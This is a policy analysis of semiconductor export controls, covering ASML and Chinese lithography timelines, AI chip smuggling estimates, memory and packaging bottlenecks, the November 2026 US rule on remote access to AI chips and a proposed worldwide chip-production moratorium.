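On December 8, 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released a defense bill that included it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within the week. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the text was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. The 150-day deadline in the April proposal may therefore not be in the final law. The defense bill also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

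The Dutch government objects mainly to American control over Dutch exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and might end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). His first priority was to get the act out of the defense bill, and he planned to argue for this in Washington on December 9 and 10.

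ASML has a lot of money at stake in China. Stanciuc puts China's share of ASML's revenue at nearly a third in 2025, while IO+'s December report puts it at about a fifth. In October IO+ reported that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually mention. China might retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials. It has also adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could be unable to obey both American and Chinese law.

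ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. If he is right, the controls could shorten the time they remain effective.

### When China might build its own machines

The AI Futures Project forecast starts from how long the same work took ASML and the wider industry. It defines success as large-scale commercial chip production, because a machine can print a few working chips years before it is reliable enough for a factory.

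One of its methods starts from the year China began and adds the time the industry took to go from early development to commercial production. The other compares China's latest prototype with the most similar old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took to get from that machine to commercial production.

| Milestone | Method | Years needed by ASML or the industry | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
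|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with domestic DUV | Whole industry | 27 to 30 | 2002 or 2011 | 2032–2038 |
| 7 nm with domestic DUV | Matching machine | 8 to 11 | 2025 prototype | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with domestic EUV | Whole industry | 23 | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm with domestic EUV | Matching machine | 12 to 14 | 2025 prototype | 2037–2039 |

These ranges point to the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s or about 2040 for EUV. They are base rates that still need adjusting for what is different about China.

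The forecast is a little less precise than it looks, because ASML is the only company that has ever brought EUV to market. It also depends on judgments about starting dates. For example, dating China's serious EUV effort to 2021 instead of 2015 moves the forecast by six years.

SMEE, the older of China's two main lithography companies, is already behind the timetable in the table's first estimate, which counts years from 1988 for the industry and from 2002 for SMEE. ASML shipped the first of its main line of immersion machines in 2009, year 21. SMEE reached year 21 in 2023, still with negligible sales of a much less advanced 90 nm machine. The estimate for a matching DUV machine is based instead on Yuliangsheng, a newer company linked to Huawei. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm machine, with mass production planned for as early as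 2027.

The most important evidence of faster progress on EUV is a prototype that Reuters reported in December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the Chinese government runs the project, apparently with extensive help from Huawei. The machine can produce some EUV light but is far from making working chips. Its builders used second-hand parts from ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, with intermediary companies hiding the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and copy them. Sources in the project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

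Some forecasters expect faster progress. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction could be consistent with the table, because ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for 13 years. His DUV prediction contradicts the table if he means machines good enough for large-scale 7 nm production. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which is closer to the base rates.

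China will probably move faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip failures such as ASML's early attempts to make EUV light with xenon. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times. The latest phase of the state's main chip investment fund aims to spend $48 billion on targets that include lithography, whereas ASML's suppliers had to justify their spending commercially. AI could also help by writing the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine needs and replacing some physical experiments with simulations. If all this halved the times in the matching-machine rows, domestic DUV would arrive in about 2029 to 2031, and EUV in 2031 or 2032.

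Some of the work China must do to build its own lithography machines is hard to speed up. A lithography company needs a capable chip factory to run real wafers through unfinished machines and help diagnose faults. ASML had TSMC, Intel and Samsung, all working at the frontier. China's SMIC is younger and smaller, and its engineers may find it harder to tell a lithography fault from an error at another step. China's optics and materials suppliers also lack the decades of commercial experience that ASML's suppliers had, and one weak component can delay the whole machine. Hired engineers and salvaged parts are more useful for building a prototype than for mass production, which needs a steady supply of identical components.

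### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

China set out to build its own lithography machines long before the export controls. SMEE was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, and a 2015 industrial plan made domestic EUV a national goal.

Dassen's argument is stronger when applied to customers. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to accept the lower yields and slower output of a domestic machine. One Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to switch on a homegrown lithography machine in its factory. Controls remove the better alternative, which gives domestic suppliers revenue and the factory experience they lack. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have already had unusually high sales for this reason, and SMIC's test of the Yuliangsheng machine may be an early sign that the same is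 happening in lithography.

China's most advanced factories still work at 7 nm, however, which TSMC reached in 2018. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. SMIC has had trouble with 5 nm yields, which suggests that multipatterning has not made up for the lack of EUV machines. Chinese-built lithography machines are not yet used to make advanced chips at large scale.

Selling machines to China also helps it become self-sufficient, because its engineers can learn by taking an ASML machine apart. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, expects Beijing to use imported machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out of the market. The controls have probably brought forward the date of the first useful Chinese machines, but nobody has measured by how much. Even if they moved that date from 2038 to 2035, Chinese factories would be short of machines until then. The case for restricting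 tools is weaker for some kinds of etching and cleaning, where Chinese substitutes are almost good enough, than for EUV.

### A slow restriction on one country

When ASML refuses to sell a lithography machine, most of the effect comes later, because the machine would have printed chips for years. A government therefore could not use this choke point to stop an AI project next month. Chips already in data centers would keep working, and Chinese developers could also look for foreign chips to buy or rent.

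The restriction lasts long because the machines are hard to copy. On the AI Futures Project's base rates, China will depend on foreign machines for 7 nm production until about 2035, whereas a tenfold cap on training compute might lose its effect in a year or two. But if the House version of the MATCH Act became law at the end of 2026, it would expire at the end of 2031, just before the earliest date in the table.

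Nine years without domestic machines would delay Chinese AI by less than nine years, because developers can also make progress through more efficient training methods. If training efficiency tripled each year, it would rise almost 20,000-fold by 2035, and Chinese developers would benefit even if their supply of chips never grew. The controls are better at keeping these developers behind competitors with more compute than at keeping them from reaching any particular capability.

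Restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China does not slow American AI developers, because ASML still sells to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and American companies can buy the chips. If the danger comes from a leading American model, the restrictions do not delay it. They might give American developers a larger lead, which the developers could use to do safety work or to go faster.

In principle, the Dutch government could slow everyone by ordering ASML to stop selling EUV machines to anybody. The order would also affect smartphones and many other products that use advanced chips. The hundreds of EUV machines already in factories would keep running. Even if chips stopped getting cheaper as a result, the delay might be only about seven months, as calculated earlier.

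## Chips, memory and packaging

A ban on selling AI chips works sooner than a ban on selling lithography machines, because it affects a developer as soon as its next order fails to arrive. But chips are much harder to track than the machines that print them, because a server full of chips fits in a crate and runs without its maker's help.

### From wafer to finished chip

The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, rely on other companies to make their chips. TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, at the 3 nm to 5 nm nodes. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then sets the dies and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense, short wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC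 calls this method chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component the four designers use.

| Component | Main suppliers | Four designers' share in 2025 | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC (about 90%) | About 12% | Heavily used, but AI designers can outbid other buyers |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | Tightest; shortage expected through 2027 |
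| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | Very tight in early 2025, looser since |

These shares are estimates. Epoch AI uses each company's revenue and likely chip prices to infer how many chips it sold, then calculates how many wafers and how much memory those chips required. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. But errors in these estimates are unlikely to explain the gap between 12 percent and 90 percent.

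Packaging was the main limit on chip output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by expanding packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. The shortage eased even though TSMC was still almost the only supplier, so a choke point can remain after a shortage ends.

In 2026, memory is the limit on AI chip production. Newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. By the end of 2025, where Epoch AI's data end, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to go in them.

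Advanced logic could become the next bottleneck because Nvidia's coming Rubin chips will use the 3 nm node. For now, AI chip designers could take about eight times their current share before using all of the world's advanced logic, though phone and computer makers would lose supply long before that.

Almost nobody outside AI buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so restricting them would slow AI with less harm to the rest of the electronics industry than restricting logic wafers would. It would also take effect sooner. TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so stopping packaging would cut off deliveries about two months earlier than stopping wafer production.

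### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license. Its main measure is total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the bit length of each operation.

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800 (989 × 16). Under the October 2023 limits, a data-center chip needed a license at 4,800, and a lower tier of controls began at 2,400. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, scored 2,368. A second measure, the score divided by the chip's area, covers small chips that buyers could combine.

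Limiting the performance of each chip does not limit the total computing power of a system that combines many chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but SemiAnalysis calculates that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend chips has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwells.

American law would not ordinarily cover a chip made in Taiwan and bought by a Malaysian company. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC's factories depend on American tools and software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the version for advanced chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory separately, so a company cannot get around the rule by buying the memory on its own.

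Chip factories may not know who will end up with a chip. BIS therefore requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip, unless BIS has cleared the designer or the factory can show otherwise. Huawei's case shows the need for this rule. According to SemiAnalysis, the company obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls.

### Reversals since 2022

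American policy has changed direction several times. In August 2022, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter ordering it to stop selling its A100 chip to Chinese customers. The Wire China (2023) reported that this put $400 million of sales at risk. General rules followed in October, but they applied only to chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. By SemiAnalysis's count, Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of them. The department closed that gap in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

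The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing tiers. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April, announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and allowed H20 sales again in July. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the unusual condition that followed, a 15 percent fee on the sales, paid to the U.S. government.

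In late 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

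Licenses did not always lead to deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records of approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, which, at $25,000 each, would be fewer than 100,000 chips.

The policy changed again in November 2026, during a smuggling scandal. On November 16, BIS filed a rule that requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. A day later, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping even the chips it was licensed to sell to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite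 US Approval* (2026) reported.

These reversals weaken the controls. Whenever Washington allows sales, Chinese companies can stock up for the next ban. They also have less reason to depend on a supplier that Washington might cut off again, and the Chinese government has warned them against buying American chips.

### How many chips got through

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimated in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The estimate excludes the H20 and other chips that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. SemiAnalysis tracks chips from factory to data center.

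The number of chips that would draw 1.5 gigawatts depends on their type. Sastry and colleagues' figure for a cluster of H100s works out at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which would mean about 1.2 million chips. Newer chips draw more power, and at 2 kilowatts each the number falls to 750,000. The 1.5 million in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* is the number for chips that draw only 1 kilowatt each.

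*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents some of the evidence of suspicious server trade with China. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the gap is innocent. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears in China's figures for this trade but not in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Prices are stronger evidence. In 2026, the average server reaching China through Malaysia or Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, which is more than ordinary servers cost and more than the average for servers going to the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

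That supports only part of their 1.5-gigawatt total. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 AI chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Earlier years account for some of the rest, but most of the total depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest flow goes through the United States.

Other estimates vary widely. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a study for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap would pay for roughly 64,000 chips at the same price. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled by all routes over the same two years. Two senior Biden officials thought there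 were about 25,000 restricted chips in China, according to Tom's Hardware, but that figure is older and now looks far too low given the trade data. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands seems well supported, and a million is possible.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied any smuggling, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for sending chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang said he learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put the company on a trade blacklist until November 24, 2026 (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026). Megaspeed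 denies wrongdoing.

The testimony confirms that smuggling happens but does not help establish its scale. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

However, sellers can act quickly once they fear punishment. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. Banks have paused loans for related projects. The legal authority behind this was years old, so the leaks seem to have come more from a reluctance to use it than from a lack of it.

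### What the controls achieved

China still gets chips, but the controls have left its developers with far fewer than their American competitors. Four American designers bought more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, leaving less than 10 percent for all others, including every Chinese designer. These shares overstate the gap in compute, because some of the American chips reached China and Huawei was using memory that Chinese customers had bought earlier.

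Those earlier purchases included about 7 million HBM stacks that Samsung shipped to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American controls cut off sales. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so that month's deliveries could have supplied about 875,000 of them. Huawei was on course to ship only 805,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis.

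Huawei's logic dies also came largely from a stockpile. Each 910C contains two dies, so Huawei needed about 2 million for both years' chips, fewer than the 2.9 million it had from TSMC. Its output in those years is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do on their own. The controls may reduce Huawei's output most after it uses up the foreign dies and memory, unless Chinese suppliers can replace them by then.

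Replacing the dies will be difficult. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC's newest process can produce a good smartphone chip but expects low yields for AI chips, which are much larger. In a simple model, the share of chips without a defect is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chip's area. With 0.3 defects per square centimeter, 74 percent of chips of 1 square centimeter would work, but only 12 percent of chips of 7 square centimeters. The defect rate is invented, but it shows how a process can be good enough for phones and hopeless for data centers.

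Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A founder has reasons to say this even if it is false, but the claim fits the supply figures.

China has made up much of its shortfall in AI chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that these chips provide almost half of Chinese AI compute. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, halving China's compute would set it back by about seven months.

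The delay in capabilities is harder to measure. A ninefold gap in compute equals 22 months of growth at the same rate, but the best Chinese models trail by much less. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible future lag at up to nine months. Chinese developers can catch up partly by copying published methods and distilling American models. The controls may have kept China from overtaking the United States, but nobody can say how far ahead Chinese models would be without them.

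### The case for selling, and the reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that America is better off if the whole world builds its AI on American technology. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia stay dependent on an American supplier. If they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have to help Huawei improve. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

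Sales also fund research. After the A100 ban in 2022, Nvidia warned that lost revenue might delay its next chip, the H100. China made $2.4 billion of licensed purchases in one quarter. At that rate, a year's purchases would total nearly $10 billion, and a 25 percent tariff on them would raise about $2.4 billion for the government.

Opponents of selling AI chips to China answer that the computing power China would gain matters more than its dependence on American chips. In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, objected to Chinese orders for more than 1.3 million Nvidia H20s, worth over $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip. H20s are particularly good at inference. IFP was also skeptical of selling weaker versions of the best chips. Its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* argued that Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the extra cost of using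 them.

The memory shortage strengthens the reply, because while HBM is sold out, chips for China use memory that could have gone into chips for other buyers. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would contain as much HBM as 430,000 B300s. Selling them during the shortage is hard to reconcile with Huang's own principle that America should have access to more advanced chips than any other country.

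The argument about dependence also assumes that Huawei could supply the chips that Nvidia does not. If a lack of memory and poor yields are holding Huawei back, extra demand will not increase its output much in the next few years. It might over a decade, because guaranteed sales would pay for better factories. Selling chips therefore looks most harmful to people who think the next few years of AI will be decisive, and most sensible to those who expect a long commercial rivalry.

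Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) presents Washington's choice as either bargaining with China over chips or strictly enforcing the controls. Rhodium expects a policy between the two.

### Stopping production everywhere

Export controls do not slow American developers, but the worldwide moratorium on new AI chips that Barnett and colleagues proposed would slow them by closing the factories that make cutting-edge chips.

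The main attraction of a moratorium on making advanced chips is that it would be easier to verify than a limit on training. To enforce a training limit, inspectors would have to know what data centers are computing, which rivals would want to hide. There are only dozens of highly advanced chip factories, and a rival could check from satellite images and electricity use that they had stopped, without seeing any secret work. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for these checks, and for spotting new factories under construction, as ready. They also think a state might impose the moratorium on its own as a last resort, presumably by force or by cutting off supplies, though they would prefer an agreement.

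They do not estimate how much the moratorium would harm other chip users, but Epoch AI's component data give an idea of the scale. The world makes about 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers a year, and the four big AI designers use about 12 percent of them. For every wafer the moratorium took from these designers, it would take about seven from makers of phones, computers and networking equipment. Older factories could keep working, and people could keep the devices they have, but new devices would stop improving or become scarce. Taiwan and South Korea would suffer most, since they are home to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned.

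A narrower ban would disrupt other users much less. Governments could close only the HBM and CoWoS lines, or let factories make phone chips but not AI chips. But satellite images cannot show which kind of chip a factory is making. Inspectors would have to work inside the factories and check designs, which Barnett and colleagues rate as needing significant further effort. The narrower ban would therefore lose some of the easy verification that makes a moratorium attractive.

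The moratorium leaves existing chips in use, so its timing matters as well. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, and waiting another year would leave more than three times as much in use. Even if wafer production stopped immediately, about 16 weeks of unfinished chips would remain. If companies completed them, the world's AI compute could still grow by more than 40 percent.

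## Data centers and rented computing

Smuggled chips still need electricity, cooling and a building. A few servers fit in an office, but the clusters that train leading models fill industrial sites that are hard to hide. Data center customers are much easier to hide, because anyone with a network connection can use one on another continent.

### Visible buildings, hidden tenants

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe draws more than 25 megawatts, so it gives off as much heat as about 17,000 household heaters of 1.5 kilowatts each. It needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which appear in satellite photographs and planning files. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the servers alone cost $1 billion, so lenders and insurers usually know about the project too.

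They may not know who will use the chips, and until November 2026 American export law hardly dealt with that question. In 2009, BIS advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rules treated shipping hardware abroad as an export, but not letting a foreigner log in to it. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips for a site in Shanghai could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

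Nvidia set its own limit shortly before the government acted. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that overseas cloud partners had to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. This limited the Chinese share of a provider's business but not the total computing power that Chinese customers could rent. If the quota had applied to chips, a provider with 100,000 could still have rented 49,000 to Chinese companies.

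### The November 2026 rule

The government responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an export-control expert who was surprised by this.

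Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Iran and North Korea. The data center can be anywhere. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents from a Japanese provider, the rule covers the provider's chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, so a later administration could approve many of them without changing the text.

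"Significant" means above a threshold of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses for single chips, added up over all the chips involved, whether they are in one data center or several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If linked sites were counted separately, an operator could stay under the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings.

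If an operator buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, it needs a license if the new use exceeds the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

Recommender systems are exempt, so online shops and social media companies can keep using rented chips to choose which products and posts to show people. BIS considers these systems less of a threat than advanced AI models. But the same chips can be used for both, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know something about what its customer is running.

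Data centers that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker against operators that already have all the chips they need than against those that plan to expand. Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate grace period of about a month.

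Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a license when a nearby American competitor does not. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and stricter export treatment.

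Advanced logic chips are presumed to be restricted data-center chips, and chip factories now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is based in a country subject to license requirements. Without this limit, a company that could not rent Nvidia chips might order chips of its own design from a foreign factory.

When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed an export classification that controlled model weights, the most valuable product of the machines it has restricted access to.

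### What the threshold allows

Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips needed to reach it. The table uses the speeds in Nvidia's data sheets, excluding the higher "sparse" figures, which assume a chip can skip some calculations. BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest TPP.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | About 5,070 |
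| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 330 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 54,000 | About 220 |
| B300 in a 72-chip rack | 60,000 | 200 |

The B300 scores much higher than the B200 because it processes 4-bit numbers faster, and these are useful mainly for inference. The two chips are about equally fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers also use for training. A company that rents B300s in eight-chip servers can therefore rent a third less 8-bit computing power under the threshold than one that rents B200s.

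Even 760 H100s can train a capable model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At the threshold, a run of that size would take about five months. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year in the two years since, a developer could now match that model in about 17 days. Leading models need far more computing power, so the rule mainly restricts frontier training and still allows smaller models and many experiments.

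A cluster at the threshold is also too small for satellites to pick out. 760 H100s draw just under one megawatt, using Sastry and colleagues' figure of 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and 220 B300s would draw about half that. Officials have to rely on contracts, payments and the operators' own records to catch customers near the threshold.

### The first weeks

Operators reacted before the deadline. Three people told CNBC that sellers were offering thousands of B300s, some originally meant for data centers with Chinese tenants (Stan, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, 2026). SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That sum would rent about 200,000 B300s for a year at late-November prices.

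Those prices come from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity. On its index, the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, as Stan reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). Asian data centers were trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers. The fall is a weak measure of the rule's effect, since Nvidia's quota was introduced during the same weeks. Rents were still far above the $4.55 an hour of a year earlier, and buyers of new B300s faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks.

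A B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, more than eight times the average declared price of the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026. The comparison is rough because that average includes cheaper models, but a gap this wide suggests that Chinese buyers cannot easily get the chips that foreign data centers are giving up.

The rule therefore moves computing power from Chinese developers to others and hardly reduces the world's total. Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of Chinese AI compute. If rented chips were half of that, losing them would cut China's compute by about a quarter. At recent growth of 3.3-fold a year, this would set China back about three months. American developers might speed up if they rent the spare chips.

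Chinese companies can also adapt. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models at home and run them abroad. They could keep each foreign site below the threshold, because inference can be spread over many small, separate data centers. Ten unlinked sites, each just below the limit, would have about 2,200 B300s in total. Using all ten for one training run would be slower, and the network needed to coordinate them might make them "linked" under the rule.

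### Objections and gaps

Companies had no chance to comment before the rule took effect because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, a form that skips much of the usual process, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. In April 2025, the industry's American trade association, SIA (2025), had objected that the government drafted the earlier Diffusion Rule without formal consultation, and called that rule "poorly calibrated". The case for skipping consultation is stronger for rented computing, since months of notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and finish training runs.

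Operators also have practical complaints. One executive told the *Financial Times* that there was no guidance on how to apply for a license (AIAIAI.FYI, *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*, 2026). Nvidia's halt on shipments to four Southeast Asian countries affects customers with no Chinese tenants. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary (Inquisitr, *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports*, 2026). BIS might reduce this harm by approving ordinary customers quickly. The rule also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals that gave Chinese companies remote access, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes these claims as "contestable." Operators who relied on the old opinions may now face doubts about business they thought was legal.

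Enforcement depends heavily on whether a company has "knowledge" of the final user. BIS requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' ownership, including indirect ownership, but a chain of resellers can give each company a plausible reason for not knowing who the final user is. Foreign governments will do part of the enforcement. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply, though its officials have an interest in keeping the industry they spent years attracting.

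Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay in America. The Remote Access Security Act would help close this gap by letting BIS control remote access even when no hardware is shipped or transferred. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation in December.

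### Checking customers

Banks have to find out who really owns an account, and cloud providers could do the same for large customers. A provider would start with the customer's registration and trace its ownership up to the ultimate parent. It would compare the names with official blacklists and check that the money comes from the company that signed the contract. After that it would watch for warning signs, such as a small customer that suddenly rents hundreds of chips or several accounts that seem to work together.

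A January 2026 American rule on chip sales to China already requires the company receiving the chips to screen its users so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finishing that rule.

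Customer checks have two advantages over border checks. The provider knows exactly how many chips each customer uses, and it can cut the customer off at any time, which a company that has sold a chip cannot do. The checks also need not affect most people, because renting enough B300s to reach the threshold costs more than $1 million a month, and few students or small businesses spend that much.

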